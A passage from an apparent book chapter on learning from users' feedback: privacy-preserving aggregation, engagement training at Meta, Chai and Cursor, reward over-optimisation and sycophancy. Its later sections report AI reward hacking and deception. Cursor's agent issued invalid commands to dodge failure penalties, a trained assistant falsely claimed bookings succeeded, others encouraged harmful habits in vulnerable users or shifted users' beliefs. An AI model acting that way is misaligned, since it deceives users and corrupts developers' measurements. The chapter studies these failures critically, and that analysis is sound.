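The total can still reveal information about one person. If the server obtains a total for 100 phones and another for all of them except the tenant's, the difference is her update. A word that only one person used may also be detectable in the total. The finished model may have memorised some of its training data, which anyone who receives the model could try to extract.

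Jiang and colleagues report that nobody has combined secure aggregation with preference training, and they think doing so would require new protocols. That seems too pessimistic for simple averaging, since the random numbers cancel out regardless of what kind of training produced the updates. The difficulty is with methods that need to examine each device separately.

### Adding noise to one preference

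Local differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a phone's report by adding noise before the report leaves the phone. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the definition for preference labels. A randomising procedure R satisfies it if, for any two true answers y and y′ and any set S of possible reports:

$$P[R(y) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[R(y') \in S]$$

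No report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another, where ε is the privacy parameter. Smaller values of ε protect people better.

For a single choice between A and B, the simplest procedure is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. The phone sends the true choice with probability α and the opposite choice otherwise, where:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

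With ε = 1, α is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. Someone who had no idea which answer the tenant preferred could be at most 73% sure after seeing her phone's report.

The server can still estimate the share p of users who prefer A. If q is the share of reports that say A, then:

$$q = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha-1}$$

If 60% of users prefer A, about 54.6% of reports will say A, and the formula gives (0.546 − 0.269)/0.462, or 60%. The developer can correct for these errors because their rate is known, unlike the rate of misclicks.

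Dividing by 0.462 makes the random error 2.16 times as large. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, the server needs 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many users near an even split to get the same precision as it would get from unaltered choices. At ε = 0.5, the phone sends the true choice only 62% of the time, and the server needs nearly 17 times as many users.

| ε | Chance of a true report | Users needed, relative to no noise | Users needed for a standard error of 1 point |
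|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.1 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 | 11,700 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 | 41,700 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 401 | 1,000,000 |

A company with 100 million users would have enough people for most of these if it were studying one question. But a reward model has to learn about thousands of kinds of answers, and few people will have compared any given pair.

The noise affects estimates of rare preferences most. If only 5% of users want something, the server needs about 20 times as many users at ε = 1 to measure that share as precisely as it could without noise. If only 1% want it, the server needs about 94 times as many. In both cases, most of the reports in favour would come from people whose phones had flipped their answers.

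The protection also weakens as a user sends more feedback. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard guarantees cover each item of feedback, while a typical user contributes many. If the tenant's phone sends ten separately randomised reports of the same preference at ε = 1, someone who takes the majority answer will guess the preference correctly about 93% of the time.

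*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes a further problem with using randomised response on ratings that have several levels. The method treats all wrong labels alike, so it is as likely to turn a 5 into a 1 as into a 4. The paper also considers a procedure that favours labels with more support in the data, and another that adds noise during training.

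Noise during training may harm preference learning more than other kinds of learning. When a model learns from a choice, its update is the difference between a push towards one answer and a push away from the other. Jiang and colleagues argue that this leaves a weaker signal, which noise can obscure. They conjecture that the number of comparisons each device needs grows with 1/ε², so halving ε would quadruple it. Their test used 120 comparisons, too few to check this, and accuracy varied irregularly as they changed the amount of noise.

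### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tested several federated systems for learning preferences, but on simulated devices rather than people's phones. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), each "device" is a group of people from a Pew survey. The system in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) learns a short numerical summary of each user's preferences. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) train a shared reward model that each device then adapts to its owner. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) keep a private adapter on each device and share the rest of the model.

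| Paper | Clients | Task | Result against central training | Sent by each client per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srewa and colleagues | Survey groups | Predict a group's answers | Alignment score about 4% higher | The whole preference predictor |
| Koo and colleagues | 10, 50 or 100 | Give helpful or harmless answers | Compared with federated methods only | Adapter (megabytes) plus 256 bytes |
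| Kim and colleagues | 34 real annotators' records | Predict choices between summaries | 64.4% correct against 61.0% | Adapter |
| Jiang and Sarkar | 5 | Predict choices between Reddit replies | About 80% correct against 75% | The whole shared model (about 330 MB) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5 | Learn from chats and Reddit votes | Loss of 0.55 to 0.70 against 0.42 (lower is better) | Adapter (about 16 KB) |

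Three of these papers report that federated training beat central training. But a developer with all the data could imitate the federated procedure on its own computers, so any advantage must come from the training method, not from leaving the data on devices. The tests are also uneven. Srewa and colleagues' central model trained on one group after another. Their federated system needed 46% fewer rounds, but each round included six passes of local training. Jiang and Sarkar's central model learned from 4 comparisons at a time, while the federated one effectively used 20, and they say the central model isn't an upper bound. They also measured accuracy on the same comparisons they used for training.

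The most interesting result, from Kim and colleagues, bears on how people who disagree can share a model. They simulated 40 users, with ten each preferring elementary, PhD-level, humorous and serious answers. After federated training, the shared model predicted choices no better than chance. But after ten steps of adjustment on each user's own data, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 52% for a centrally trained model given the same adjustment. They attribute this to averaging, which cancels out the opposing preferences but keeps what the devices have in common, the ability to tell a humorous answer from a serious one. Each device then only has to learn which kind of answer its owner prefers.

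With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the cancellation was uneven and the shared model favored the majority. After ten steps of adjustment, average accuracy was 62%. Sampling the four groups equally during training raised it to 92%. Training twice as long without equal sampling raised it to 91%, so the imbalance mostly slowed learning. With the 34 real annotators, ordinary federated averaging reached 63.0% and the version with balanced groups reached 64.4%. That gap could easily be chance, since it comes from a single training run and 1,700 test comparisons.

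Koo and colleagues' system handled conflicting preferences better than Wu and colleagues' scheme, in which a server combines models of each owner's choices. With 100 clients, an AI judge preferred the system's answers to those of an untrained model 60% of the time for helpfulness and 92% for harmlessness, compared with 43% and 76% for Wu and colleagues' scheme. But the extra 256 bytes per round are a profile of the user's preferences. The server sorts users by these profiles and sends the profiles to other devices, so the system keeps the conversations private but not the preferences learned from them.

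*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) describes existing systems of this kind as often requiring a lot of computing and communication, and as very sensitive to differences between users. Phones would add problems that a laboratory computer doesn't have, such as batteries that run out and owners who rarely give feedback.

### Private statistics at Apple

Apple has deployed a simpler system on a much larger scale. Its paper *Learning with privacy at scale* describes how the system counts things such as popular emojis across hundreds of millions of users. A phone whose owner has opted in converts an emoji into a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with a probability of about 12%, which corresponds to ε = 4. The server discards IP addresses and any link between records, so Apple can't tell whether two reports came from the same person.

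An ε of 4 is weak protection on its own, because one report can be 55 times as likely under one true answer as under another. Apple therefore also limits how often each phone reports. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a limit of two reports a day for a statistic on which websites should play video automatically.

In 2025 Apple extended the approach to its AI features. To find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, it polls random phones on whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. The answers include enough noise that Apple can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. For longer texts, Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to some phones. Each phone picks the one closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails and reports its pick with noise added. Apple uses the emails picked most often to generate test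 and training data.

A developer could use the same procedure to ask which of several answers a phone's owner would prefer. But Apple's statistics measure what people write about, not what they want an assistant to say, and counting picks from a list is much easier than training a reward model. Apple said in 2025 that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, starting with iOS 27, Apple asks users to opt in to training on their data because it needs the data to make Siri work well.

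### Predicting one person's norms from similar people

Devices could also share preferences to predict what one person wants rather than to estimate an average. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) proposes this for settings such as privacy, where people tired of being asked accept the defaults. Collaborative filtering recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. Here it would predict norms, or rules about what a person's assistant must or must not do.

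Suppose a weather app asks the tenant's assistant for her contacts, and she has never said whether it may share them. The assistant knows some of her other preferences, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour):

| | Share location | Share calendar | Share contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.8 | −0.6 | Unknown |
| Ana | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Ben | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The tenant is much closer to Ana than to Ben. If Ana's view gets a weight of 0.9 and Ben's gets 0.1, the prediction is −0.77, and the assistant refuses the app's request. A prediction near zero would create no norm. The assistant would ask the tenant directly if the prediction was uncertain or the subject was sensitive, and it would repeat the prediction from time to time in case her preferences had changed.

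One suggested measure of distance between users treats an unknown preference as maximum disagreement. New users then look unlike everyone else, so the assistant would have to ask them more questions. People with unusual preferences would also have few close neighbours, which is a nuisance for them but better than the assistant making a confident wrong guess.

Serramia and colleagues propose a method but report no experiments. Their proposal goes too far in one respect. It would turn a strong preference for an action into an obligation to perform it, but someone who is happy to share her location may not want her assistant to share it every time. The method also needs profiles of many users. Koo and colleagues' system handles part of this on the device, where each phone learns which other users' summaries to rely on, but the phone must first receive those summaries.

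### What the server can no longer check

A developer who can't see individual users loses much of the information needed to correct the estimate. Fake accounts are the clearest example. In the earlier example, adding 100 coordinated votes for A to those of 1,000 evenly split users raised A's share to 54.5%. Under randomised response, fake accounts can skip the randomising and always report A. At ε = 1, the server's correction counts every report of A as 1.58 votes and every report of B as −0.58. This is accurate on average for honest users but overcounts the fake votes, so the estimate rises to 59.8%. At ε = 0.5 it rises to 68.6%, so stricter privacy gives each fake account more influence.

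Secure aggregation also prevents the server from spotting a wildly abnormal update. The standard defences, such as taking the median of the updates, need to compare individual updates, and they assume that honest ones are similar. Jiang and colleagues describe a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may send the same updates, and no existing method can tell them apart. This weakens the paper's argument that distributing the training makes it more robust.

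Jiang and colleagues suggest partial defences. A few trusted devices could define a normal range for updates, or the server could check that an update doesn't change the model's answers to questions where the safe answer is known. They also propose treating users whose preferences lie too far from a shared starting assumption as attackers, but that would exclude people who sincerely hold unusual preferences.

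Reweighting has a similar problem, because it requires knowing who gave feedback. Phones could add noise to their owner's language or country before reporting it, but the noise makes small groups the hardest to measure, and those groups often need a larger weight. Apple's threshold of hundreds of people protects anyone with an unusual prompt, but in a system for learning preferences it could also hide a blind user's need for answers that work with a screen reader.

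Kim and colleagues' method finds groups without collecting anyone's choices. Each user joins the group whose reward model fits best, as in the robot experiments described earlier, but here the user's phone tests the fit. The server can then sample the groups equally. In the simulation with four groups, the method recovered all four exactly. The server must still track each phone's group, which may be sensitive information if the groups align with religion or politics.

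Another approach lets the data leave the phone. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, from October 2026, announces a system that moves the computation to servers, where secure hardware shields the data from the operator. Outsiders can verify its privacy guarantees, and Google says the change improves speed, accuracy and the range of devices that can take part. In principle, such hardware could check for duplicate accounts and reweight individual records, then release only totals with a little noise added. Users would have to trust the hardware and whoever verifies it. The system also wouldn't distinguish the distrustful community from the attacker, since their feedback could look the same even to someone who read all of it.

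## Training an assistant on pooled feedback

A reward model that slightly overrates cheerful answers does little harm if a developer only uses it to measure answers. But once the developer trains an assistant to score highly on it, the assistant becomes more cheerful than its users need. Training can turn any error in the reward model into a habit of the assistant, and further training strengthens the habit. Several companies have published results from training on their users' reactions and describe some of these habits in detail.

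### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The team trained Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, to give answers that get more Love reactions, the heart emoji users can add by pressing and holding an answer. Users add one to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts because Meta has enough traffic to collect plenty of them, their meaning is clearly positive, and they predict whether new users stay. Each 10-point rise in a new user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who give hearts might have stayed anyway.

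The team built a training set of a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label for whether the answer received a heart. Answers with hearts made up 10% of the set, about a hundred times their natural share, so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. The team treated all other answers as negative, although not giving a heart is poor evidence that a user disliked the answer. On later conversations, the reward model scored an answer with a heart higher than an answer without one about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it tended to mark down proper refusals.

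Han and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. For ten versions, they compared the average score it gave each version on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the live rate of hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. But none of the ten had been trained on the reward model's scores, so the result is weaker evidence about versions trained to raise those scores.

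Next, the team trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward model for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the one for safety had a weight of 0.3, while the weight of the one for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Each reward model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness and safety models could not lower the score of an unhelpful or unsafe answer to a prompt used for hearts.

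Meta compared the versions in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Answers with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change from baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
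| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million answers. Because Meta assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the training caused it. The reported 95% range is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate one. These ranges are too narrow because they were calculated as if every prompt were independent, when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. Correcting for this would probably still leave a clear gain for the aggressive version, but it might not for the moderate one.

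The test can't show that people got better answers. With every version, more than 99.8% of answers received no heart. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, so they are weak evidence of how well the chatbot explains a lease. Han and colleagues also don't report whether more users stayed, although they chose hearts partly because hearts were linked with staying.

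The reported loss of helpfulness is 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answers about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it probably affects far more answers than the extra hearts do.

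The trained versions sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. For example, when a user typed gibberish several times, it replied with a farewell each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

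The farewells are easy to count, but they explain little of the 28% gain. If each extra "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, the farewells would have raised the rate by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the change in tone, which is harder to judge. A warmer reply to someone having a bad day may be a real improvement, but counting hearts isn't enough to tell that from charm.

### Why more training can make answers worse

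Reward hacking means raising a measured score without producing what the score was meant to measure. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the score but makes the answers worse. There is reason to expect over-optimisation when the score is based on an imperfect estimate of users' shared utility function.

Choosing the answer with the highest score selects for scoring errors as well as quality. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that the two vary equally. On average, half of the winning answer's lead is then error, so the improvement is real but smaller than it looks.

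The other reason is that training moves the assistant towards answers on which the reward model has little evidence. Meta's reward model learned about farewells mostly from conversations that were ending. The trained assistant began to use farewells after greetings, where they had been rare, and the reward model still scored them highly. Because training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, it tends to favour answers for which the reward model's estimates are least accurate.

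Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising an assistant against a learned reward model can eventually make it worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised an assistant against those. The true score rose at first and then fell, but the smaller model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

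For best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the true gain R closely followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the assistant's answers from those of the starting version, α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly errors build up. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but needed a larger d to get the same effect.

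More data raised the peak, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how slowly. In their model, if the developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K, the gain in true quality is at most:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the assistant further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation, so the amount of safe training grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant, going from a million comparisons to 100 million would raise the limit by about 15%.

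This weakens the argument that an assistant's huge number of users would make the estimate much better. The theory is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about similar answers, whereas real reward models generalise. But Aouad and colleagues also trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger model to judge answers in place of people. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, though a simple logarithm fitted almost as well. The larger model had a single set of preferences, so the experiments leave out disagreement between users.

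### Training for engagement

Companies had been optimising chatbots for their users' behaviour before Meta's experiment. Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a Chai user would continue the conversation after an answer. They labelled the last answer or two in each conversation as failures and the earlier ones as successes. The chatbot, which they didn't retrain, wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

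In their A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. The most informative test ran for 30 days and compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the answer without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
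|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, which can come from impulse. Return visits are still imperfect evidence, especially on an app that offers company to people who may be lonely.

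Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes a longer effort with similar products. The company developed 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and ran a week-long A/B test with users for each of the next eight.

The team trained models to predict five signals: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. They kept only continuing and thumbs-up, which they found the most reliable. Their main evidence was that these two mostly agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which response was better. This method is cautious, but it favours signals that add little to the annotators' judgments.

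The team used even these two signals only to supplement the annotator-based reward model when ranking candidate answers, and added the best answers to the next training set. It did not use the signals as direct targets for reinforcement learning, both because of the biases towards farewells and against clarifying questions and because the predictions of the signals depended on the mood of the earlier conversation instead of the quality of the latest answer.

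Seven of the eight public generations increased engagement. The team measured breadth, the number of users active on a given day, and depth, how much those users did. The 11th generation raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the 14th raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Training didn't cause all of these increases, since some generations also added features. In the ninth, image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7%. A week of extra use also can't show whether users benefited.

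The 12th generation is a rare public example of over-optimisation in a live product. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Another reward model, trained on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Being wary of high win rates is sensible, but one failure is weak evidence for a precise threshold.

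Reward models can also go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats with 61% accuracy on its own batch but only 50% to 51% on the next three, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch raised accuracy to between 63% and 67%. The characters and subjects may have changed along with the chatbot, so its new answers may not explain the whole drop.

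Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. The new version was also 10% faster, which may account for some of the difference, since Chai found that a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

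Cursor's agent, Composer, learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. To read a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in a set format, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The reward gave too much credit to these questions, which Meta's users had undervalued. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

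Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code, which users can run, but less so for conversation, where some users reacted to the unnecessary warmth with a heart.

### Users whose approval is easy to win

A chatbot that says goodbye too often does so with many users, so someone is likely to notice. An assistant that behaves well with most users and badly with a few is a greater danger. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce such an assistant. Language models simulated the users, writing their replies and deciding how satisfied they were. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant on the equivalent of thumbs-up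 and thumbs-down ratings, then started another round with the new version.

The assistant was a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. At first it behaved well in most settings, but it became harmful within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

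At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded it. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained assistant encouraged these users' harmful habits but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

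Averaging feedback over all users doesn't prevent an assistant from learning to give harmful encouragement to a vulnerable minority. Suppose such encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. Encouraging everybody would cut average approval by about 67 points, but encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 1.4 points. An assistant that can tell the groups apart therefore scores best by treating them differently. It needs only some clue in the conversation to tell them apart, and the result held even when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible.

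The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying to talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) often changed little. Adding the safety examples improved these scores even where the harmful behaviour remained.

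These experiments show that training can find such users if they exist and the assistant can recognise them. They don't show how common such users are or how strongly real people would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that running the experiment on real people would be costly and ethically difficult. I find the first point convincing for a product with hundreds of millions of users, since 2% of 100 million is two million people.

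In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) also use simulated people to study how misalignment can emerge when models compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead uses real participants in the United States, Britain and India, who talk with a model about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change, and some of those decisions have real stakes. Running such a test on the same model before and after training on user feedback would provide much of the evidence that Williams and colleagues lack.

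### When the assistant changes what people prefer

An assistant can win approval by giving people what they already reward, but it could also do so by changing what they reward. The next round of training would then treat the changed preferences as evidence of what people want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Ten rounds therefore total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing scores zero, an assistant trained to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him, even though the original Bob would have objected.

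Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also lock those preferences in. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer measured his preferences, the assistant would keep showing them to him even after he had begun to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either gave the assistant a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing. They also point out that one can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. The same scores could describe a welcome change, such as the assistant introducing Bob to exercise.

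With a pooled estimate, the feedback loop between training and preferences involves the whole user population. Suppose 55% of users prefer reassuring answers to plain ones, so the developer trains the assistant to reassure. After each round of training, a tenth of the users who still prefer plain answers come to like the new style. After five rounds, 73% of users prefer reassurance, and the developer may conclude that the first estimate was right about which style most users prefer but understated how many prefer it. The share also rises if nobody's taste changes but a tenth of the remaining users who prefer plain answers leave after each round. In that case, 67% of the users left after five rounds prefer reassurance.

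Training can favour an assistant that changes its users' preferences even when it doesn't directly reward those changes. Meta's reinforcement learning for its characters optimised one answer at a time, so it gave no direct credit for changing what a user would like the following week. But the team also chose between versions using week-long tests of engagement, which would have favoured a version that formed new habits in its users within that week. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the period over which an assistant is rewarded removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

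A developer could detect the change by keeping a random group of users on an older version and later asking users of both versions to choose between the same answers. If their choices differed, the new version would probably be the cause, as long as similar numbers of people had left each group. The developer would still have to decide whether the influence was good. An assistant that leads a tenant to expect answers that quote her lease has also changed her preferences, but few people would want to undo that change.

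### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to give users' reactions a small weight. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the moderate version had a third of the aggressive version's weight on them. It achieved about 35% of the aggressive version's gain in hearts with 28% of its loss in helpfulness, but it also produced 62% of the increase in farewells and all of the increase in safety violations. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and regard it as a good balance, but its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. Some side effects therefore appear even at a small weight, which may only make them harder to notice.

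A firmer approach is to set a minimum helpfulness score that hearts can't make up for. Suppose a useful answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for hearts, and a charming one scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the charming answer wins by 6.9 to 6.2. If answers must score at least 7 for helpfulness before hearts count at all, the useful answer wins. Han and colleagues suggest such a constraint for future work. It would probably stop the farewells to people typing gibberish, but it relies on the helpfulness model being accurate, and training could exploit that model's errors too.

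A different kind of constraint limits how far the assistant moves from its starting version, and Meta's team already used a penalty for this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It helped avoid the decline after the peak but didn't raise the peak.

Developers can also use the signals to select answers instead of as a target for reinforcement learning. When Chai picks the best of four answers, the user only sees an answer that the original chatbot wrote. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is at most about 0.64, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Selection gives less protection if the developer then trains on the selected answers, as Meta did for its characters, because the effect can build up with each generation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues got similar harmful results from a method that trains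 on selected conversations. Meta's approach was probably safer mainly because it relied mostly on annotators' judgements.

Finally, developers can track features of style, such as emojis, stock phrases and length. The *CharacterFlywheel* team compares these features in preferred and rejected answers to see whether any of them alone makes an answer more likely to be preferred. It also checks the model after each stage of training. Removing a feature from the reward model's input doesn't always stop the feature from becoming more common. When the team stripped out all emojis before scoring, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now also cleans up the training prompts.

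Fresh data helps with over-optimisation in general, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. In one of Meta's tests, reinforcement learning on prompts from recent conversations increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with using older prompts. Cursor gives a similar reason for its five-hour cycle. But with frequent retraining, each version also learns sooner from people influenced by the last one. Neither fresh data nor a count of emojis would expose an assistant that lies about a booking, because a user who believes the lie gives a thumbs-up.

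## Checking the estimate against what people want

If a user gives a thumbs-up because they mistakenly believe a booking was made, a reward model may still have correctly predicted the thumbs-up. To check whether the model also accurately estimates what the user wants, the developer needs evidence other than the signals used to train it.

### Four tests

A developer can put an estimate through four separate tests:

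1. Does it predict new signals of the kind it learned from?
2. Does it agree with other signals, such as return visits or experts' judgements?
3. Does it match what a representative sample of people say they want?
4. Does it improve people's lives over time when an assistant acts on it?

The first test is the easiest to run because the developer already has the data. Meta got a strong result on a test of this kind, with a correlation of 0.95 between its reward model's scores and the rate at which users gave hearts in live use.

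But a good result on the first test is little evidence of a good result on the last. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about their deposits and get the confident "no, he can't", and 800 of them give a thumbs-up. Another 1,000 get the answer that quotes the lease, and 600 give a thumbs-up. A reward model that predicts 80% and 60% for the next tenants is exactly right. If 500 tenants in the first group later lose their deposits and only 300 in the second do, training an assistant on those predictions will lead to 200 more tenants in every thousand losing their deposits. The predictions would be just as accurate if the losses were reversed, because the calculation doesn't include what happens to the deposits.

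An experiment on personal conflicts found a similar split, with the larger effects on things that a quality rating doesn't measure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considering hypothetical conflicts rated sycophantic answers 0.63 points higher for quality than other answers and said they were 0.82 points more likely to come back. They were also 2.08 points surer of being in the right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship. These are intentions in imagined situations, and some people in a conflict really are in the right.

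### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

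Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests could miss this. Suppose flattery increases the total reward only when other signals make up more than a third of it. Two changes that each raise that share from 20% to 30% would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 40%.

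Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, describe how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

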